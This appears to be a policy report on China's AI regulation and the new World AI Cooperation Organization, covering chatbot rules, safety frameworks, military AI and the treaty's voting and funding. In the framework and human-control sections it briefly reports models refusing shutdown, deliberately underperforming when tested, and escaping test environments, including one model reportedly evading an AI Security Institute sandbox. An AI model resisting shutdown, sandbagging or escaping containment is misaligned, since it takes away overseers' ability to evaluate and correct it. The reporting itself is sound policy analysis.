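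Officials state the claim to leadership least directly. Xi told the Party in 2016 that all countries should decide on the international order through consultation, and "not by a single country or small minority". Yet Xinhua's *White paper highlights China's contribution to promoting global governance* (2026) describes China as taking "the lead in practicing true multilateralism". A country can lead by convening others without dictating to them, but only if the others can change the result. In 2017, Zheng Yongnian advised China to "formulate" rules together with partners, and not to "write" them as the United States had done. He thought American rules had worked because of American power, and that China had not yet developed enough power of its own.

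Several Chinese scholars have doubted that China should want to lead global governance. Huang Renwei, a social scientist in Shanghai, said in 2017 that China could not lead it, because it would have to keep every pledge it made abroad whatever happened at home. He was talking mainly about climate policy, but the worry applies to any promise to provide public goods. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) found the same tension between "global ambitions and financial restraint" in the June white paper.

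## Whether China's own AI rules support the offer

China's interim measures on chatbots and other generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, two months before Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Other governments can therefore compare what China recommends with what it requires of its own companies. Chinese officials check what a chatbot tells the Chinese public much more closely than they check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its operators.

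### The binding rules

China has no single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that the government promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then gave priority to the economy. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

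The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written separate rules for each kind of AI product, often together with other ministries. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* argues that this lets officials respond faster to new technology. Companies that break the rules face fines and other penalties, mostly under older laws on cybersecurity and data.

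| In force | Rule | Main effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | They must register algorithms that can influence public opinion |
| January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" | They must label deepfakes and similar synthetic media |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | They must use lawful training data, control output and pass an assessment before public release |
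| September 2025 | Labelling measures | They must put visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content |
| January 2026 | Revised Cybersecurity Law | No new duties; the law now has a general clause on AI |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on companion AI | They must check users' ages and may not offer virtual partners to minors |

The newest of these rules covers programs that simulate a personality or an emotional bond. The CAC and four other authorities adopted it on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. Providers must sign an agreement with each user and record details such as the user's age and guardian. The authorities still encourage companion services in principle, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China,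 a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore.

Some industries have further rules. Financial regulators now forbid training models on personal information and require a firm's risk committee to approve high-risk uses of AI, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Financial firms must also report their use of outside models to the CAC.

### One chatbot from training to release

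A Chinese company that wants to offer a general chatbot to the public must train it on data that comes from lawful sources and respects intellectual property and personal privacy. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, set numerical thresholds for these duties in its 2024 basic security requirements for generative AI services, which became a national standard in 2025. Under these requirements, the developer samples each source of text and drops any source in which more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.

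The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks involve violating "core socialist values", nine involve discrimination, five involve commercial offences and seven involve the rights of individuals, such as privacy. The last two concern accuracy in sensitive services, such as medical advice. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable.

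The eight risks under socialist values include inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. TC260 requires at least 50 questions on each of them and on each of the nine discrimination risks, and 20 on each of the others. These minimums set the subject of 1,130 questions, of which 400, or about 35%, cover the socialist-values risks. The purely political share is smaller, but no subject matters more than politics to a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is fit for release.

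The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a second set. A third set contains acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of them. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the chatbot silent on politics, because it has to answer these questions in ways that officials accept.

None of the 31 risks concerns a model that helps make a biological weapon or deceives its testers. In the document's general provisions, TC260 tells developers to watch for both dangers but sets no test for them.

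Because a public chatbot can influence opinion, the company offering it must register its algorithm and file a security assessment. The CAC's provincial office reviews the file and can question the model itself, and the national office makes the final decision. After release, the company must label the chatbot's output clearly for users and put hidden identifiers in file metadata, according to Business Standard. Officials can also take enforcement action later. The CAC's Shanghai office has run special enforcement campaigns among generative AI companies, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

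These checks affect what the models say. In tests collected in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, leading Chinese models refused to answer or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, or repeated the state's account. The foundation is an American research group critical of Beijing, but it draws on several independent sets of tests.

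The interim measures apply only to services offered to the public inside China. A laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research therefore does not have to file it, although an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) could escape from a laboratory too. The measures also do not protect people abroad. A hospital in Kenya that downloads a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, is not covered by the rules on filing, labels and complaints, but the model may still reflect its political training. Three European assessments cited by Jamestown found that leading Chinese models distorted information on subjects well beyond China's domestic politics, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A hospital with engineers could remove some of this distortion by training the model further.

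### The voluntary layer

China deals with the most severe dangers mainly through texts that are not legally binding. The most detailed is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee published on 14 September, after versions in 2024 and 2025. According to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the series is meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The series is therefore the closest China has to a domestic version of its international principles.

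TC260 sorts risks into those inside the technology, those from using it, and wider effects on society, and lists countermeasures for each. It describes reported cases in which models refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or escaped a test environment into real systems. In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that people may fail to predict or control how fast it develops. Few government-backed documents are so direct about this danger. Yet TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance.

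The new version has an appendix on agents. A Korean comparison, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, points out that the appendix's recommendations resemble the way a company manages staff. Each agent should get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve dangerous operations, and the company should cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it.

TC260 also wrote Chinese foreign policy into the framework. It lists other countries' export controls among the risks of the technology itself, alongside faulty chips and stolen models. Its criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews. An interrupted chip supply can do harm, but it is a different kind of problem from a model that deceives its testers. A government that adopted the whole framework would also be taking China's side in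 a trade dispute.

Some of these voluntary measures are becoming firmer. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI founder Brian Tse called the first of its kind in the world. Once adopted, the standard would bring some frontier risks under binding rules.

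Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments that an industry alliance published in December 2024, AI Safety in China reported. An expanded version in July 2025 added pledges on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. The commitments carry no penalties for companies that break them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, said it would follow up through disclosures and testing, according to the technology site IT Home.

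One company has since held back a product because of a danger that no Chinese rule required it to test for. In August 2026 the Beijing developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which is almost as good at hacking as the leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, and admitted that it could not control how people modified them once they were public. A delay gives defenders time to repair their software, but it only postpones the risk.

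China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which is based on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. The association does not test frontier models itself, but CAICT and some of its other members do. Some of their tests resemble foreign ones, such as those on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

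Singer and colleagues found that several of the association's leading figures, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, seem truly worried about catastrophic risks, but they think the government supports the association more out of a wish to take part in global discussions. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the framework's 2025 version, Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace the association as China's main representative abroad.

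### Human control and the pace of development

For years, Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI. Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI chose the quotations to show that Beijing is open to cooperation, so its list leaves out less encouraging remarks.

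The official texts have become more specific about loss of control. In the 2024 framework, TC260 said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Commenting on the speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of the risk for AI in particular. But she doubted that Chinese leaders worry about the same thing as foreign safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, or a preference for domestic technology.

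Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials rank loss of control below several other dangers. CAICT gave it "medium-low priority" in a report on AI risks because it seemed unlikely soon, though it would be very severe, according to AI Safety in China. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks of AI, beginning with hostile forces that use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten political security. The full list, in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, also includes cyberattacks, leaked secrets and foreign monopolies, but not an AI that escapes human control. Chen's ministry exists to protect the state, so the list may reflect the ministry's view of AI more than the whole leadership's.

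Recent test results give officials reason to treat loss of control as a higher priority. In May 2026, Concordia AI's tests found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. That month Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

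On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about these calls and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI the same day.

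The two are easier to reconcile given what Amodei had asked for. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger". A slowdown on those terms would have kept China in second place. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo spoke of spreading "threat narratives" of all kinds, which could refer to warnings about China as well as warnings about AI. His remark therefore does not show that Beijing thinks the risk is imaginary.

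The next day Guo cited the new framework and said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). Guo did not say in either set of reported remarks on what terms China would slow its own developers. This is the main weakness in the Chinese position. If AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow, as TC260 warns, then rules on permissions and approvals may come too late, and governments will have to discuss the pace of development. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown that week, because he thought it would let China win. Catherine Thorbecke argued in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that both countries should slow the race and let their companies share safety information directly.

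China has shown more interest in delaying the release of models than in delaying their development. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described a "willingness to slow model releases", which she linked to a competition that Beijing expects to last a decade. In DigiChina's collection, she predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse but doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving inside the laboratory.

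### Military AI

China published a position paper on regulating military uses of AI in 2021, calling on countries to "seek consensus" through dialogue and set up a governance system to prevent disasters. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu repeated the commitment at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and asked governments to prevent lethal weapons that operate "without human intervention", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*. In November 2024, Xi had agreed with Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

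China's definition of the weapons it would ban is narrow, however. In papers submitted to UN talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what its makers expected. Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

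China's record at the international summits on military AI is mixed. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other governments in a call for responsible military use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but China and the United States did not. None of these texts was binding. China may have objected to the forum, since it prefers the UN, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was also non-binding and made outside the UN.

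China's military diplomacy includes human control, the central principle of its civilian programme, but not the methods of enforcing it. Civilian developers face filing, testing and labelling requirements. The interim measures cover only services to the public, so they do not bind the armed forces, and WAICO's work is limited to civilian AI. Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield, citing the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. Military planners could as easily take his article as a reason to speed up.

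### Standing, and what others could copy

On one reading of this record, China has earned the right to offer a model because it regulates AI more than the United States does. The comparison is largely true at federal level. The US government now relies on a voluntary arrangement for the most powerful models, whereas a Chinese company needs official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public. China also has national rules on labels and on AI companions for children, which the United States lacks. These rules protect ordinary users, which foreign critics overlook when they describe Chinese regulation as nothing but censorship.

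China's rules compare less well on the dangers of frontier models. California and the EU place binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models, while China relies mostly on voluntary documents. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's collection that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general models that companies build products on. She thought Chinese officials had treated the safety of these models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged, and that the tone had changed as they caught up.

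The other reading is that China's rules depend on controls that most states could not or would not copy. Filing works because the CAC can keep an unapproved service off the market and Chinese companies supply most of that market. Foreign firms find it hard to offer public AI models in China, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026*. A small country that depends on foreign chatbots has much less power, and developers might leave if it demanded 2,000 test answers before release. In a democracy with strong free speech protections, courts would probably strike down a test for political loyalty.

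This objection is strong against the filing system as a whole but much weaker against its parts. A government can require labels, age checks for companion programs, or human approval of an agent's riskier actions without censoring anyone. The EU's AI Act also requires labelling. China does not ask other countries to adopt its filing system.

None of China's binding rules requires a Chinese developer to test a model for the safety of people abroad, which matters to countries that take up the offer. In October 2026 China introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases. Arcesati had written in July, when the press first reported possible restrictions, that it was unclear whether Beijing feared unsafe models or the loss of its technology.

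## How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

A government that takes up China's offer will deal mainly with WAICO rather than with the Chinese regulators who approve chatbots. WAICO's treaty is the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Klerk.ru reports that Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the official text. Magliveras, who analysed the main articles in August 2026, shows that the treaty leaves many details for the members to settle later and allows the organisation to start work with only three members.

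### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual meeting in Shanghai. He wanted governments to cooperate so that AI would develop for the good of all, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, and by June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting everyone to join, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reported. But no country had formally announced its membership before the day of the signing, almost a year after Li's proposal, according to Reuters's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

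The signing ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The next day, the Foreign Ministry and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), met the signatories' representatives to discuss AI governance and industrial cooperation, as Zhang reported in *世界人工智能合作组织（WAICO）推进会成功召开* (2026). The CAC was not among the conveners, which suggests that Beijing treats WAICO more as a matter of diplomacy and economic development than of regulation.

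Twenty-nine states signed on 16 July, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster China Central Television. By 3 November the total had reached 38, an NDRC official said at a press conference reported by Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. China calls all 38 "founding members", including those that signed after the ceremony.

Most of the states called members are still not formally members. The day after the ceremony, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet republics, counted "29 member states". Those states had signed but not ratified, so none was yet a member.

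### Purposes, functions and the civilian limit

According to Magliveras, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Its members are to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, build an open and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrow the AI divide by making the technology more accessible, and deal with its risks together. The wording on risk, which calls for AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy, would fit easily into a G7 text.

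The principles reflect Chinese diplomacy more clearly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". China has used that phrase for years to describe its Belt and Road programme, and 38 governments have now signed the treaty containing it.

Article 3 lists six functions:

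- running a platform that matches members who need AI products or services with members who can supply them
- cooperating to build up members' AI skills and capacity
- coordinating AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and helping different countries' systems to work together
- cooperating on science and technology, including an open-source ecosystem
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work
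- cooperating with other international organisations

Safety is one of the organization's four purposes, but none of its listed functions is devoted to it. The list does not mention testing models or recording accidents, the main work of Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts. The Council could probably choose to include such work under governance rules or technical standards. The platform, the capacity-building and the open-source work all help spread AI more widely, and members could start on them without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

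Article 3 also confines WAICO to civilian AI. This keeps autonomous weapons off its agenda, along with the disputes that have divided governments at the summits on military AI. The boundary will be harder to draw for products with both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software is both a commercial tool and a weapon, so a member that did not want to discuss it could say the subject was military.

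### The Council and the Secretariat

WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat. Unlike many international organisations, it has no smaller executive board that meets more often than the full membership. Every member sits on the Council, which makes the decisions and holds a plenary session each year. It elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so China has no permanent right to the chair. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies.

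Magliveras notes that the agreement gives no further details of the chairperson's powers, and expects the Council's rules of procedure to supply them. The Secretariat could matter more from day to day. If no executive board meets between the annual sessions, the permanent staff in Shanghai will probably prepare the Council's papers and run its projects. To judge how far China controls WAICO, a government would therefore need to look at who appoints the head of the Secretariat and where the staff come from, as well as at the voting rules.

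### How a vote works

Article 7 sets a quorum of two-thirds of all members. The members present then try to reach consensus, which in international organisations usually means that nobody formally objects. If every effort to agree fails, they vote, and a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large contributors.

With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.33, so 20 must attend. If all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. If all 38 current signatories were members, the quorum would be 26 and the majority 18. The three-member case in the table matters because three ratifications are enough to start the organisation.

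| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only the quorum attends | Votes to block it | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 |

A proposal can therefore pass with the support of fewer than half the members (14 of 29, or 18 of 38). That could happen only if many members were absent, but small states with few diplomats often miss meetings. The rule also limits China. In a Council of 38 with the minimum attendance, China would need 17 other votes to pass a proposal, and nine states could block it.

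Magliveras gives lower numbers, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three. Rounding 13.33 and 1.33 down gives these figures, but a two-thirds requirement means rounding up, because 13 of 20 is only 65% and one of two is only half.

His numbers would be right if one of the members present abstained. Voting rules of this kind normally count only votes for and against. The UN General Assembly, for example, treats members who abstain as not voting. So 13 votes are enough when 19 of the 20 members present vote for or against, and one of two members can decide alone if the other abstains. If five of the 20 abstained, ten states could decide for an organisation of 29. The Council could reduce this risk by counting abstentions as votes in its rules of procedure, though this would make decisions harder to reach.

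The correction does not remove Magliveras's main worry, that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement. Even if both members in a quorum of two must agree, two governments could take decisions in the name of a world organisation. The danger is greatest at the start, when the Council has to adopt its rules of procedure and financial regulations and set members' contributions. Signatories that ratified later would join an organisation whose rules the earliest members had already written, unless all signatories had agreed on the texts beforehand.

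### Who pays

Under Article 9, WAICO's members pay annual contributions, and the organisation may also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these additional contributions, which may not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help to fund an organisation that coordinates standards for its own products, if the Council saw no conflict. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services, including to non-member states.

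The agreement bases members' annual contributions on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The postal union has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council may also take account of each member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model.

Under a class system, each class stands for a number of units, and a member pays according to its share of all the units. WAICO has not yet set its scale. In a hypothetical case where one large member took 50 units and each of the other 37 took one, the large member would pay 50 of the 87 units, or about 57% of the budget, and each of the others just over 1%. Poor states could then belong at little cost, but the organisation would depend on one government's payments. With equal votes, the others could outvote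 the largest contributor on the budget, but it could threaten to leave.

### Joining and leaving

Article 10 opens membership to every state, subject to the Council's approval. The 38 signatories join by ratifying. Other states can join by accession, which means accepting a treaty without having signed it.

The need for Council approval makes membership slightly less open than it looks. An application without consensus would presumably go to a vote, where a third of the members voting, plus one, could keep a state out without giving a reason. With three members and the minimum attendance, a single government could do so. This condition is still much looser than the Global Partnership on AI's requirement of shared democratic values, because an applicant does not have to show anything about how it governs itself.

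Under Article 17, a member that wants to leave must give written notice and name a departure date at least a year after the notice. Leaving does not cancel obligations that have already arisen, such as unpaid contributions. Magliveras suggests that some members may consider withdrawing if few other states join.

### What WAICO can require of a member

Members' clearest duty is to help fund the organisation. They must also accept the Council's decisions on internal matters, such as the budget, new members and subsidiary bodies, even when they voted against them.

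WAICO's functions under Article 3 are promoting, coordinating and sharing. None of them lets its staff inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a government. Members can keep their existing AI laws or have none. WAICO has no direct authority over companies because they are not members, and it cannot oblige China to give anyone chips, models or training. Its matching platform connects suppliers with customers, but suppliers decide whether to offer anything.

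Magliveras thinks WAICO could go further and adopt binding principles and guidelines on AI without a new treaty. An international organisation has the powers its members give it, and the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the UN also has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if its charter does not list them. WAICO's Council could argue that it cannot align members' governance rules without the power to bind them. An outvoted government could reply that it had agreed only to coordinate its policies, not to be bound by a two-thirds vote. The government's argument seems stronger, because states usually grant such a power explicitly. The members could still agree to create one.

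WAICO's technical standards could matter without legal force. A health ministry with few engineers might adopt one for hospital software simply because it was ready to use, and suppliers would then have a reason to build to it. Magliveras also suggests that the UN could include WAICO itself in its Global Dialogue, alongside the states that belong to both. WAICO's members would then have another channel for positions they had already agreed.

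### Whether the agreement is in force

Under Article 15, the agreement takes effect after three ratifications, two fewer than the Council of Europe's AI convention requires. The low threshold makes an early start likely but does not guarantee wide support.

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it on 6 November 2026, in a decision published by Xinhua. Three days later, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said the early ratification showed China's sincerity as the organisation's initiator and host. According to Xinhua, he also said China would press ahead with bringing WAICO into operation, so it was not yet operating.

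Russia followed by a shorter route. Its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the agreement, the state news channel Vesti reported on 18 November. Under the general law of treaties, acceptance can bind a state as fully as ratification. The decree also required Russia's Foreign Ministry to notify China, the treaty's depositary, which keeps the original and receives notices from other governments.

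Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date on which both the agreement and the Russian decree, No. 1532, take effect. The date probably applies only to the decree. Many Russian government acts take effect seven days after publication, and 26 November fits that rule if the decree was published on the day of Vesti's report. The agreement also needs a third state to ratify or accept it before it takes effect, and none had publicly announced doing so by early December. A third government may have notified China quietly, but Chinese officials had publicised every other step and had good reason to publicise that one.

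It is therefore most likely that in early December 2026 WAICO had 38 signatories, two of which had completed their domestic procedures, and that its founding agreement was not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* lists the agreement as "adopted" on 16 July 2026, which is correct for a text that governments have agreed on, even if it does not yet bind them.

Only two of the 38 signatories ratified the agreement within five months of the signing ceremony, though that is a short time. Many signatories need a parliament's approval and may take longer. A signatory with doubts can leave the agreement unratified instead of withdrawing.

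### The first meeting in Beijing

Delegations from the signatory states held a preparatory meeting in Beijing in November 2026, though Iranian media called it WAICO's first summit. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, who heads the secretariat of Iran's body for developing AI, told the state broadcaster IRIB that he hoped the Council would hold its first formal session the following month. Under the agreement, that could happen only if a third state completed its ratification first or the signatories chose to apply the treaty provisionally.

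The delegations worked through the organisation's main documents in four specialised sessions covering the structure of the Council, the Secretariat, and the financial rules and procedures. Fatemizadeh said Iran had taken part in all four and made many proposals, but he would not describe most of them because the texts were not final. These documents will set out how to treat abstentions, who runs the Secretariat and how much each member pays. Negotiating them among all the signatories reduces the risk that the first three members will write them alone, although only the Council can adopt them.

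Fatemizadeh disclosed one proposal, for a department of AI ethics within WAICO. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, he argued that a government should pursue technical progress and ethics together, without letting either hold back the other, and said several countries had welcomed the idea. This is Iran's own account of their response, and he did not name the countries.

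The agreement would allow such a department, since ethical AI is among its purposes. Permanent staff would give the subject a place in the organization that the list of functions does not. The department's effect would depend on its mandate. It might advise members who asked for help, publish guidance, or study complaints about particular systems, and each task would need a different budget and degree of independence from governments. Fatemizadeh gave no details on these points.

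Another Iranian delegate, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi of the Foreign Ministry, asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and AI models, and said that unilateral coercive measures were widening the gap between countries. He also raised military AI, which the agreement excludes from WAICO's work. According to IRIB, Ghaebi blamed American and Israeli use of AI for an attack on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, in which he said 168 pupils died. Members can make such statements at meetings, but WAICO would have no mandate to investigate them or propose rules in response.

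### How formal the organisation is

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for formalisation. Applying their five tests to the signed agreement gives a score of 5. The table shows this new score, which is not from their study, beside a stricter count of what was in place in November 2026.

| Feature | In the signed agreement | In place in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published charter | 1 | 1 (published, probably not in force) |
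| Secretariat | 1 (Article 5) | 0 (rules in draft) |
| Own funding | 1 (Article 9) | 0 (no scale of contributions) |
| Decision procedure | 1 (Article 7) | 0 (no formal Council session) |
| Clear list of members | 1 (Article 10) | 1 (38 signatories, most yet to ratify) |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

Guey and colleagues also scored the Council of Europe's convention before it was in force, so WAICO's score of 5 is the one to compare with the other institutions on their map. The EU's AI Act has the same score. The scale records whether an institution has certain parts, not how much power those parts have, so a treaty that requires little of its members can score as highly as a law that companies must obey.

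The stricter count depends on some judgement. Someone who accepted only ratified members would remove the point for the list, giving a score of 1, the same as before the signing. All three features still missing depend on a third ratification and on the documents that delegations were drafting in Beijing.

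## Which states joined, and what they were offered

Thirty-eight governments have signed WAICO's founding agreement. The fullest list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. It names 37, which the table arranges by region and date.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
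|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
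| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

SESEC counts Russia as an Asian state. The 38th government signed between August and early November, too late for this list.

Official sources confirm more of the second column than of the first. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only six of the 29 in its 16 July announcement: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, on a website mainly about cars, lists all 29 and matches SESEC's list, though both may have copied the same source.

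Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reproduces the official notice on the eight later signatories. Another version, EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, lists the same eight countries but gives different names for the officials from Brunei, Sudan and Tanzania. allAfrica's *Le Soudan signe un accord dans le domaine d'intelligence artificielle* put the total at 35 on 31 July because it left out Georgia and Tanzania, whose ambassadors signed separately that day.

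The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange, a Chinese state body, estimates that the 37 states cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to SESEC. The population estimate is generous, since the states have about two-fifths of the world's people by current figures. China accounts for more than a third of those people.

No major Western democracy signed, as The Rio Times reports in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*. SESEC's list also lacks several large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. But most signatories were among the 118 states that took part in none of the seven AI initiatives the UN's advisory body had sampled.

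### How China gathered support

For a year no country announced that it would join, and then 29 signed at once. AI Central's newsletter article *China Plants The Flag* infers that China had done a good deal of private diplomacy. China had also been gathering support in public for two years, mostly at the UN.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, called for international cooperation to help developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

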